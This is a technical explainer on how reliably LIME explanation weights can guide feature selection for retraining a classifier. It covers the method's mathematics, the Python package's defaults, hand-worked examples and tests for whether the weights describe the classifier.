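# Using LIME weights to select features for retraining a classifier: how reliable they are and how to test them

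## How LIME assigns weights, and what feature selection asks of them

A classifier is a program that learns from examples whose classes are known, then sorts new examples into those classes. It uses features, which are recorded properties of each example, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the words in an email. Feature selection means choosing a subset of the features, and retraining here means fitting a new classifier on only that subset. A smaller set is easier to collect and inspect. The new classifier sometimes predicts better too, since useless features add noise.

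LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a trained classifier by giving each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature moved the prediction toward a given class and negative if it moved the prediction away. It treats the classifier as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the original article by January 2025.

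Practitioners also use LIME weights to select features. To reduce the number of features in a classifier that has a hundred or more, they run LIME on many of its predictions, average the absolute weights for each feature, and retrain on the features with the highest averages. Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, did this with recorded clinical interviews. They used cross-validation to compute LIME weights for training speakers whom the explained classifier had not seen, then retrained a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on the 15 acoustic features with the highest mean absolute weights. For comparison, they also tried sets of 15 features chosen at random, by lowest p-value in statistical tests, by permutation importance (the accuracy a classifier loses when one feature's values are shuffled),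 and by SHAP, a method related to LIME that divides a prediction among features using a rule from game theory. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) also includes LIME among its methods for scoring features. Tsetlin machines are classifiers built from logical clauses.

### Three conditions for "reliable enough"

For this task, LIME weights are reliable enough if three conditions hold:

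1. The weights describe the classifier. Features with large weights are the ones that its output really depends on.
2. A repeat run, with a different random seed for example, selects much the same features.
3. The retrained classifier does at least as well as one built on the same number of features chosen by a simpler method.

Any one of these can hold while another fails. A rule that always keeps the first 15 columns of a spreadsheet gives the same result every time but describes nothing about the classifier. Weights can also describe a classifier accurately and still point to features that nobody should keep. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on words such as "Posting", which has no connection to either view. That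 word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The weights correctly showed that the classifier relied on the word, but the word would not help classify text from other sources.

The third condition requires LIME and the method it is compared with to select the same number of features, because otherwise a difference in accuracy might come from the size of the set rather than from which features were chosen. The other method must also take less computation than LIME. Such methods are easy to find; a t-test on every column, for example, takes almost no computation. LIME uses 5,000 classifier outputs per explanation by default, so explaining 1,000 predictions takes five million. Ribeiro and colleagues reported just under three seconds per explanation for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, which comes to most of an hour for 1,000 predictions.

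Whether the condition holds can depend on the classifier. In the depression study, the neural network reached 82% accuracy on the test speakers with LIME's 15 features and 72% with the features chosen by statistical tests. The random forest reached 65% with LIME's features and 66% with randomly chosen ones.

Research on LIME has mostly dealt with the first two conditions. Knab and colleagues sort the known problems into five groups, three of which matter here: the perturbed data may represent the neighborhood of the example badly, the simple model may fail to match the classifier, and the explanation may change from run to run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, show how researchers now measure the last two. They measure the match with R-squared, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the simple model reproduces. For repeatability,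 they explain the same example several times and average the cosine similarity between every pair of weight lists, where 1 means that the lists are proportional. A few large weights can dominate that similarity, so it may stay close to 1 even when features near the cut-off change order, which can change which features are selected. The 2016 article also covers parts of the retraining task: a recall test on classifiers with known features, a formula for global importance, and an experiment in which crowd workers removed words before retraining.

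### From one prediction to a set of weights

LIME first translates the example into interpretable features, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the word *refund* is present" or "age is between 28 and 37". Every statement is true of the example, so LIME represents the example as a row of ones. The classifier may use a very different representation, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words).

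LIME next makes altered copies of the example, called perturbed samples, by randomly switching some of the statements to false. It turns each row of ones and zeros into an input the classifier can read, either a text with some words missing or a table row with other values filled in. It then passes every copy to the classifier and records the output. For classification, the output must be a probability, and the package's source file *lime tabular* raises an error if the classifier returns only a label. With more than two classes, LIME explains the probability of each class separately.

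LIME gives each copy a proximity weight between 0 and 1, so that copies that differ more from the original count for less. A setting called the kernel width controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a simple surrogate model, normally linear, to the classifier's outputs, with the ones and zeros as inputs. The surrogate's coefficients are the LIME weights.

In symbols, the explanation of an example $x$ is

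$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $f$ is the classifier, and $f(z)$ the probability it gives to the class in question.
- $z'$ is a perturbed sample as a row of ones and zeros, and $z$ is the same sample as an input to the classifier.
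- $G$ is the family of allowed surrogate models, and $g$ is one of them. For linear models $g(z')=w_0+w_1z'_1+\dots+w_dz'_d$, where $w_0$ is the intercept, $w_j$ is the LIME weight of feature $j$ and $d$ is the number of interpretable features.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the proximity weight, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the kernel width.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared loss, the total squared disagreement between surrogate and classifier with nearby samples counting for more.
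- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite if more than $K$ weights differ from zero, which limits the explanation to $K$ features. They used $K=10$ in their simulated experiments. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so they approximated the solution in two steps. They first selected $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives some coefficients to exactly zero, and then set the weights of those features with an ordinary least-squares fit.

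LIME limits each explanation to $K$ features so that people can read it. This is a problem for a team that wants to rank a hundred features, because a feature that just misses the top $K$ gets no weight in that explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a short customer message is a complaint, and only two words in the message matter, "broken" and "again". Keeping or removing each word gives only four combinations, so one can try them all. The proximity weight halves with each word removed. The last column gives the fitted surrogate model's output.

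| "broken" present | "again" present | Classifier output | Proximity weight | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.922 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.456 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.756 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.289 |

The surrogate is $g=w_0+w_1z'_1+w_2z'_2$. Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared loss to zero gives three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
2.25\,w_0+1.5\,w_1+1.5\,w_2&=1.6\\
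1.5\,w_0+1.5\,w_1+1.0\,w_2&=1.3\\
1.5\,w_0+1.0\,w_1+1.5\,w_2&=1.15
\end{aligned}$$

The 2.25 is the sum of the four proximity weights, and the 1.6 is the sum of the outputs, each multiplied by its proximity weight. The other numbers are the same sums restricted to rows where one word, or both, is present. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives $w_1-w_2=0.3$, and the full solution is $w_0=0.289$, with LIME weights of $w_1=0.467$ for "broken" and $w_2=0.167$ for "again".

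The weighted R-squared measures how well the surrogate fits the classifier's outputs. The weighted sum of squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's is 0.0044. The weighted sum of squares of the classifier's outputs around their weighted mean of 0.711 is 0.1272. The weighted R-squared is therefore $1-0.0044/0.1272=0.965$.

LIME's weight of 0.467 for "broken" is an average of two effects. Removing "broken" lowers the probability by 0.4 if "again" stays in the message and by 0.6 if "again" has also been removed, but a linear surrogate has only one weight for each word. The proximity weights put two thirds of their total on messages that keep "again" and one third on messages that lack it, so the average is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.4+\tfrac{1}{3}\times0.6=0.467$. The same calculation for "again" averages 0.1 and 0.3 to give 0.167.

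Changing the kernel width changes the LIME weights, even when the classifier and the message stay the same. A very wide kernel makes the proximity weights equal, and the LIME weights become 0.5 for "broken" and 0.2 for "again". With a very narrow kernel, they approach 0.4 and 0.1. "Broken" therefore counts for 2.5 times as much as "again" at the wide extreme and four times as much at the narrow one. R-squared doesn't reveal this either, because with equal proximity weights it is 0.967, practically the same as before. It measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier within a neighborhood, not whether the neighborhood was sensible.

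### Default settings

The method leaves a good deal open (the distance, the width, the way of making copies), and most users accept whatever the Python package does. The package changes slowly. PyPI, the index from which Python users install software, still lists 0.2.0.1 as the current release, and Anaconda's *lime* page has a build of that release from June 2020. The LIME documentation and the source code, with some details from two theoretical papers discussed below, give these defaults:

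| Setting | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | Value falls in the same quartile (or category) as the example's | Word is present |
| How LIME alters the example | Draws a new bin for every column, then a value inside it | Removes random words, every occurrence of each |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine, multiplied by 100 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × square root of the number of columns | 25 |
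| Surrogate model | Ridge regression, penalty 1 | Ridge regression, penalty 1 |
| Features returned | 10 | 10 |

For feature selection, the setting in the last row should be changed first. A user can raise the number of returned features to the number of columns, or set the package's own feature selection to "none", which makes it ignore the limit. The default, "auto", also differs from the 2016 article's method, the Lasso, which is still available. When the limit is six or fewer, "auto" adds features to the surrogate one at a time. When the limit is higher, it fits a surrogate on all the features and keeps those with the largest contributions.

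#### Tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the tabular version of LIME in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME splits each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a perturbed sample, it draws a bin for each of these columns separately, at the bin's frequency in the training data. It then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin, with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in the bin. The interpretable feature is 1 if the drawn bin contains the value of the example being explained, and 0 otherwise. For a categorical column, LIME draws a category at its training frequency and records whether it matches the example's category.

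LIME perturbs each column separately, so the perturbed samples don't preserve the correlations between features. Even if age and years of work experience are correlated in the training data, LIME will still generate 19-year-olds with thirty years of experience and run the classifier on them.

The proximity weight depends only on how many columns landed in a different bin. The Euclidean distance between two rows of ones and zeros is the square root of the number of places where they differ. The source code also takes a square root of the kernel in the 2016 article, which makes it $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, so a given width reaches about 1.4 times as far in the package as the same number would in the article's formula. (Garreau and von Luxburg print the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ columns. The documentation and the code both have $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which for 16 columns is 3 instead of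 3.46.)

With these settings, a perturbed sample that differs from the example in $k$ of $d$ columns gets the proximity weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{1.125\,d}\right).$$

A sample that differs from the example in every column still gets a weight of 0.41, about two fifths of the example's own weight, regardless of the number of columns. A typical sample differs in three quarters of the columns and gets 0.51. Few samples are close to the example. The chance that a sample matches the example's bin in every one of $d$ columns is one in $4^d$, so about one of the 5,000 samples does with six columns, and essentially none do with twenty. LIME's explanations for tables are therefore only weakly local under default settings. A user can set a smaller kernel width, but Garreau and von Luxburg's bounds show that the number of perturbed samples needed for stable LIME weights then grows steeply.

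Ridge regression, the default surrogate, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero. The penalty has little effect at its default strength because it has a factor of 1, while the loss is a sum over 5,000 samples. Garreau and von Luxburg found the result indistinguishable from ordinary least squares at reasonable kernel widths. With a very narrow kernel, most proximity weights drop close to zero, so the loss shrinks and the penalty starts to have a noticeable effect.

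#### Text

For text, LIME removes words from the document, so it needs no binning. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), LIME first draws how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws which ones. If "good" occurs ten times and LIME removes it, all ten occurrences are removed. The documentation recommends treating occurrences at different positions separately only if the classifier uses word order in some way.

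The cosine distance between the perturbed text and the original depends only on the share of distinct words removed. The package multiplies this distance by 100, so the default kernel width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A text missing half its distinct words gets a proximity weight of about 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets about 0.02. This neighborhood is much tighter than the default for tables.

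Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they show that the choice can change the sign of a word's weight. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2.

### What a weight means

With binning on, a LIME weight compares one range of values with the other ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the value that the weight settles on when the number of perturbed samples is large. For a very wide kernel it is

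$$w_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid b_j=b_j^*\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins per column, $b_j$ is the bin that a perturbed sample drew for feature $j$, $b_j^*$ is the example's own bin, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over perturbed samples. The overall average $\mathbb{E}[f(z)]$ is itself a mixture, with a share of $1/p$ from the example's bin and the rest from the other bins. Substituting that mixture simplifies the formula to

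$$w_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid b_j=b_j^*\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid b_j\neq b_j^*\bigr].$$

So a weight of 0.2 on "age is between 28 and 37" means the classifier's output is 0.2 higher on average when age is in that range than when it is in one of the other three.

Their formula for narrower kernels reduces to the same difference, except that the two averages give more weight to samples whose other features fall in the example's bins. The hand calculation above is a small case of this, with two thirds in place of one half. At the default width the shift is tiny. With 16 columns, each of the other features falls in the example's bin in about 26% of the weighted neighborhood, against 25% with no kernel. A default LIME weight on tabular data therefore describes the effect of one feature's range, with everything else averaged over nearly the whole spread of the training data.

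This makes it harder to compare features. Suppose that the classifier's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from its lowest value to its highest, and that the values are evenly spread. The average outputs in the four bins are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The LIME weight is then −0.5 for an example in the bottom bin, −0.167 in the second, 0.167 in the third and 0.5 in the top one. The feature has the same effect throughout its range, but its weight is three times as large in the outer bins as in the inner ones, because the average output in an inner bin is closer to the average of the other three. If a bin's average output equals the average of the other three, the weight is zero, however much the classifier depends on the feature. Two examples that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same weights apart from sampling noise, but a small change that moves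 a value into another bin can change the weights completely.

For text, the corresponding result of Mardaoui and Garreau is that, again with a wide kernel and up to a constant, a word's weight is the classifier's average output when the word is present minus its typical average output when some other word is present. If the classifier is itself linear, the weight is roughly 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value in the document. TF-IDF, a common way to turn words into numbers, is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. A word with a modest coefficient can therefore get a large weight in a document that repeats it often. LIME only removes words, so words that do not occur in a document get no weight there.

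A user can also switch off binning for numerical columns. LIME then draws values from a normal distribution with the column's own spread and fits the surrogate to those values divided by the column's standard deviation. The weight becomes a slope, the change in the classifier's output for a rise of one standard deviation in the feature. For the straight-line case above, this slope is the same wherever the example lies, which makes it better than the binned weights for comparing features. However, a slope misses effects that change direction across a feature's range. If both very low and very high body temperatures raise a predicted risk, a straight line through the whole range may be nearly flat, while the binned version would give the extreme ranges a clear positive weight.

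With binning off, the bell curve LIME samples from is centered on the column's mean in the training data, unless the user turns on `sample_around_instance` to center it on the example. By default, then, the slope for an unusual example comes largely from samples that look little like it. When the limit on returned features is above six, the "auto" setting ranks features by the size of the weight multiplied by the example's standardized value. That value is always 1 with binning on, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With binning off, it is zero for any feature on which the example is exactly average, and that feature drops to the bottom of the list even if its slope is the steepest.

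## Checking whether the weights describe the classifier

LIME weights are faithful if they correctly show which features the classifier relies on. Users can't check this directly for a black-box classifier, because they don't know which features it relies on. For some simple kinds of classifier, mathematicians have worked out which weights LIME must give, so users can compare those weights with the classifier's known structure. For other classifiers, users must rely on tests, three of which are quick enough to run before selecting any features.

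### What the mathematics guarantees for tables

The most useful guarantee, which Garreau and von Luxburg proved, is that a column's LIME weight approaches zero as the number of perturbed samples grows if the classifier's output does not depend on that column. This holds for any classifier with a bounded output, including every classifier that returns a probability. Because LIME draws each column separately, whether a perturbed sample keeps the example's bin in the unused column does not affect its other values. The classifier's average output is therefore the same either way. With 5,000 samples, the weight is a small random number instead of exactly zero, so a small weight is not evidence that the classifier uses a feature.

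The reverse does not hold, since binning can also give a weight of zero to a feature that the classifier uses. For a linear function, $f(x)=\lambda_1x_1+\dots+\lambda_dx_d$, the weight of feature $j$ settles at

$$w_j=\lambda_j\Bigl(\tilde\mu_{j,b_j^*}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq b_j^*}\tilde\mu_{j,b}\Bigr),$$

where $\tilde\mu_{j,b}$ is the average of the values that LIME draws in bin $b$ of feature $j$, and $p$ and $b_j^*$ are again the number of bins and the example's own bin. The formula assumes that all columns are numerical and binned, that the example lies within the range of the training data, that LIME fits the surrogate by ordinary least squares on many samples, and that its built-in feature selection is off.

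The LIME weight is thus the feature's coefficient times the difference between the average of the example's bin and the average of the other bins. It doesn't depend on the kernel width, but it depends heavily on the number of bins. Suppose a feature is evenly spread from −10 to 10 and the example's value is slightly above 0. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the weight is 3.33 times the coefficient. With five bins, the example falls in the middle bin, whose average is 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the weight is 0 whatever the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features, and going from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

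The formula applies only roughly to logistic regression, the most common linear classifier. Its predicted probability is an S-shaped function of the weighted sum of the features, and only the middle of that curve is nearly straight.

#### The surrogate's error at the example

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyzed a simplified LIME that draws perturbed samples from a normal distribution and measures their actual distance from the example instead of counting changed bins. They found that even when the function being explained is linear, the surrogate's output at the example generally differs from the function's, and drawing more samples does not remove the error.

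Binning has the same effect in the actual package. Suppose a single feature is evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the classifier outputs the feature's value. For an example at 0.74, in the third bin, the surrogate outputs the bin's average, 0.625. The error of 0.115 remains however many samples LIME draws. The surrogate can still rank features correctly despite this error, because the weight is positive, as it should be, and any feature the classifier ignored would still get zero.

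#### Trees and functions that switch

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives the same output throughout each box. Garreau and von Luxburg found artifacts in LIME's weights for models of this kind. To see how these arise, suppose a tree uses two features, each with four bins, and outputs 1 if both are in their top bins and 0 otherwise. In the example to be explained, the first feature is in its top bin and the second is in its bottom bin, so the output is 0. Changing only the second feature can raise the output to 1, but changing only the first has no effect.

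With a very wide kernel, the first feature gets a weight of 0.25, because the output averages 1/4 over samples in that feature's top bin and 0 over the rest. The second feature gets −0.083, because the output averages 0 over samples in its bottom bin and 1/12 over the rest. At the default width, the weights are 0.22 and −0.11, so the first feature's weight is about twice as large in magnitude, even though only the second feature can change this prediction by itself.

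LIME measures distance by counting changed bins, so it treats a distant region as close if the region shares most of its bins with the example. The resulting artifacts also appear with random forests, because a forest averages many trees and LIME's weights for an average of models are the averages of its weights for each model. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the artifacts are less visible with many columns, where distant regions less often share most of their bins with the example.

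Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, raise a related objection. They consider a function that switches between two formulas according to the sign of one feature. In their experiment the output is $2x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or less, and $5x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. For an example with a negative $x_6$, only $x_2$ matters locally. But about half of LIME's perturbed samples have a positive $x_6$, so $x_4$ gets a weight as well. If $x_2$ and $x_4$ have the same spread and the example lies in the same bin on both, the weight of $x_4$ is more than twice that of $x_2$. (Amoukou and Brunel themselves plot the weights of $x_1$ and $x_3$, which are not zero either. With the coefficients they print, the function never uses those two features, so sampling noise is the likely cause.)

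This is a serious fault for somebody who wants to understand one prediction. It does less harm in feature selection, because the function uses $x_4$ for many other examples.

#### Kernel widths that hide a feature

In the simplified LIME of *Explaining the Explainer*, an unlucky kernel width can remove an important feature from the explanation. The proximity weights shift the center of the samples from the column's mean toward the example, and the kernel width decides how far. If the center lands on the midpoint of the example's bin, the samples inside the bin have the same average value as those outside, and a linear function's weight for the feature is zero. Rearranged, the condition that Garreau and von Luxburg derived is

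$$\sigma^2=s^2\,\frac{x_j-m_j}{m_j-\mu_j},$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, $s$ the standard deviation of the samples, $x_j$ the example's value, $m_j$ the midpoint of its bin and $\mu_j$ the column's mean. Such a width exists only if the example lies beyond the midpoint, as seen from the mean. For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674. An example at 0.45 loses the feature at a width of about 0.58.

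They demonstrated this with the function $10x_1-10x_2$ and eight features that the function did not use. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the weight for $x_2$ vanished but the weight for $x_1$ did not.

In the package itself, the kernel width doesn't affect the weights for a linear function, because it drops out of the formula. It can affect the weights for a nonlinear classifier. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with a smooth nonlinear model of wine data, one feature's weight changed sign as the width grew. They recommend a large width for this reason, and consider the default satisfactory. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and used LIME to explain its predictions for the fifth of the applicants they had held out. When they halved the kernel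 width, 20% of the LIME weights changed sign.

### A cancellation worked out by hand

Interactions between features can also cause cancellation, even without binning. The table below gives a classifier's outputs for the four combinations of two interpretable features, with the same proximity weights as in the complaint example.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Classifier output | Proximity weight | Surrogate output |
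|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.633 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 0.333 |

Feature 1 raises the output by 0.2 when feature 2 is present and lowers it by 0.4 when feature 2 is absent. The first effect has two thirds of the proximity weight and the second has one third, so the LIME weight is

$$w_1=\tfrac23\times0.2-\tfrac13\times0.4=0.$$

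For feature 2, the same calculation gives $\tfrac23\times0.5-\tfrac13\times0.1=0.3$. A user who kept only features with large weights would drop feature 1, although removing it always changes the output by either 0.2 or 0.4.

Whether the weight of feature 1 is exactly zero depends on the kernel width. The weight is close to 0.2 with a narrow kernel and close to −0.1 with a very wide one, so it passes through zero at some width in between.

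In this case the fit gives a warning. The weighted R-squared, calculated as in the complaint example, is $1-0.04/0.085=0.53$, compared with 0.965 there.

### Measuring the fit on fresh perturbed samples

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's near the example. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating it on the perturbed samples that LIME has already drawn. New samples give a better estimate, because a surrogate with many features partly fits the noise in the samples used to fit it. If the kernel is so narrow that only about 200 samples have much influence, a least-squares surrogate with 100 irrelevant features will reach an R-squared of about 0.5 on those samples, but about zero or less on new ones.

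The check is to draw another few thousand perturbed samples in the same way, run the classifier on them, and compute the weighted R-squared on these samples of the surrogate that LIME has already fitted.

No single R-squared threshold works for every case. Under the default settings for tables, even a perfectly linear classifier gets a low R-squared, because the surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature value falls in the same bin as the example's. The surrogate therefore cannot reproduce changes within a bin or tell the other three bins apart. If the features are evenly spread, R-squared is roughly 0.6 for an example in the outer bins of every feature and 0.06 for one in the inner bins, yet the weights can be exactly what the theory predicts in both cases. Text has no bins, so a low R-squared there is better evidence of a problem.

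A high R-squared can also be misleading. If we halve all the effects in the cancellation example and add a third feature that raises the output by 0.6 regardless of the other two, the weighted R-squared rises to 0.95. Feature 1 still has a weight of exactly 0, although removing it moves the output by 0.1 or 0.2. R-squared is high because the third feature accounts for most of the variation and the surrogate fits its effect correctly. R-squared can also stay constant while the weights change, as it did in the complaint example when the kernel width changed.

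The root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the gap between the surrogate's output and the classifier's, is a useful second measure. If the classifier's output barely changes near the example, R-squared may be low even though the surrogate's output is always within 0.01 of the classifier's.

#### How LIME compares with newer variants

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, used RMSE to compare LIME with two variants. LEMON draws all its samples from a ball around the example, so it doesn't need proximity weights. HF-LIME, the paper's own method, samples the same way but replaces the linear surrogate with one whose slopes can change at certain points. The comparison covered five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, and measured each surrogate's error on 50,000 fresh samples. Averaged across all settings, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's,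 and HF-LIME's was 65% lower.

These are the average errors at LIME's default kernel width for two of the classifiers, on a probability scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Random forest: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME | Neural network: LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
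| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

LIME does badly here. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, and LIME's error exceeds that twice for the neural network. The comparison favors LEMON and HF-LIME, because the test samples come from the same kind of ball on which they fit their surrogates. The results are still good evidence that LIME's surrogate can be very inaccurate close to the example. They don't show whether LEMON or HF-LIME would rank the features better, because Shrestha and colleagues did not compare any weights with the features that the classifiers used.

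#### A noise feature at the top of the list

In one simulation, a poor fit did coincide with a wrong feature. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, generated data whose labels depended on four interacting numerical features, added eight noise features, and switched about 15% of the labels at random. He trained a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, and explained three of its predictions using a variant of LIME with a Lasso surrogate. He binned only the four real features and ranked features by coefficient times value.

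| Prediction explained | Classifier output | Surrogate output | R-squared | Noise feature *num2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 | Outweighed by the real features |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | Fairly large contribution |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 | Largest contribution of all |

At the 90th percentile, the surrogate's output was within 0.04 of the classifier's. Judged only by comparing the two outputs at the example, the explanation would have looked good, but its R-squared of 0.40 made it look poor. Three predictions are too few to show that R-squared generally tracks the quality of the weights.

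Any fit measure also depends on LIME's samples, and Hall warns that many of these may be unrealistic. A high R-squared may then mean only that the surrogate matches the classifier on unrealistic inputs. To check this, a user can convert real held-out examples to the same yes-or-no features and compute the weighted error on those too. If the fit is much worse on the real examples, the weights mainly describe how the classifier behaves on inputs it won't receive in use.

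### Recovering known features from a transparent model

The second check uses a classifier whose features are known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words for any one review. For each of the 400 test reviews in a dataset, they used LIME to pick ten words and computed recall, the share of the words the classifier used that appeared in LIME's list. Average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both datasets.

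This is direct evidence that LIME can find the right features, although the test was lenient. Wrong words in the list don't lower recall. If a tree used four words for a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones scored 100%. The order of the words didn't affect the score either, but it does matter when keeping only the top 15 features. The experiment also used 15,000 perturbed samples per explanation, three times the package's default, and LIME settings tuned by cross-validation.

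A user can run a stricter version on their own table:

1. Choose a few columns and generate an artificial label from them, with at least one interaction.
2. Train a transparent model on that label, such as a shallow decision tree.
3. Read off which columns the model actually uses.
4. Run LIME on many of its predictions with the settings planned for the real classifier, and count how many of the used columns are among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of used columns.

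The result means little without step 3, which is easy to skip. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) points out that a model trained on artificial data may not have learned the rule that generated the labels. If LIME's weights disagree with that rule, the fault may lie with either LIME or the model, which the paper calls the blame problem. Reading the true features from the model itself avoids this problem.

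The sizes of the weights are harder to score than the presence of features, because the correct size can be defined in several ways. For logistic regression, some researchers use the coefficient, which is the same for every example, and others use the coefficient times the example's value. Binned LIME estimates neither. The formula for linear functions implies that a feature with a large coefficient should have a small weight when the example is in an inner bin. A user who compares weights with coefficients would wrongly count that small weight as an error.

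The choice of agreement measure also matters. In an example from Akhavan Rahnama, the true importances of three features are 0.32, 0.2 and 0.42, and an explanation gives 0.21, 0.3 and 0.12. The cosine similarity is 0.81, although the explanation ranks the features in reverse order. For feature selection, a rank correlation or the overlap between the top-$k$ lists is a better measure.

The main weakness of this check is that it tests LIME on a transparent model instead of the classifier of interest. If LIME fails on a shallow tree, there is little reason to trust the same settings on a forest of 1,000 trees. But LIME could succeed on the tree and still fail on the forest, which may contain interactions whose effects cancel.

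### Deleting the top-weighted features

The third check uses the real classifier. For each explained example, it replaces the $k$ features with the largest weights by neutral values, such as the column averages, and measures how far the classifier's probability moves. It then does the same with $k$ features chosen at random, repeating the random choice many times. If the weights are faithful, replacing the top features should move the probability more than replacing random ones. Without the random comparison, the result is hard to interpret, because a shift of 0.2 may be large for one classifier and small for another.

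The deleted features should all have weights of the same sign. If one feature raises the probability and another lowers it, deleting both could leave the output unchanged even if both weights are right. Deleting the features with the largest positive weights should lower the probability, and deleting those with the most negative weights should raise it.

Amoukou and Brunel use a related test. They set the top $k$ features to zero, then the bottom $k$, and measure how much the classifier's average error changes each time. Comparing with the bottom features is easier to pass than comparing with random ones, since the ranking only has to be roughly right at its two ends. The test also uses the true labels, so its result depends on both what the classifier relies on and whether relying on it was correct.

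Deletion can miss important features. In the cancellation example, deleting feature 2 moves the output from 0.7 to 0.2 and deleting feature 1 moves it to 0.5. The ranking passes the test, but the result doesn't show that feature 1 has a weight of zero. Deletion also misses words that back each other up. If a classifier gives a high probability when either of two words is present, deleting only one of them doesn't change the output. In Ribeiro and colleagues' recall test, a method that removed one word at a time did poorly on decision trees because a single removal often had no effect. Testing several values of $k$ helps, since larger deletions are more likely to remove both words.

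The test result also depends on the values that replace the deleted features. An age of zero is unrealistic for a loan applicant. The average age is realistic, but average values for several features can still combine into a person who could not exist, and the classifier never learned how to treat such a person. Akhavan Rahnama notes that the choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores best in a comparison, and that a shift in the output may reflect the classifier's odd behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Retraining the classifier without the deleted features avoids those inputs, but it means testing a different classifier.

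### Finding out which one is at fault

When LIME gives weight to a feature that should not matter, the cause may be LIME or the classifier. If LIME is wrong about the classifier, the user should change LIME's settings or use another method. If the classifier really relies on the feature, as it did on the word "Posting", better LIME settings will not help.

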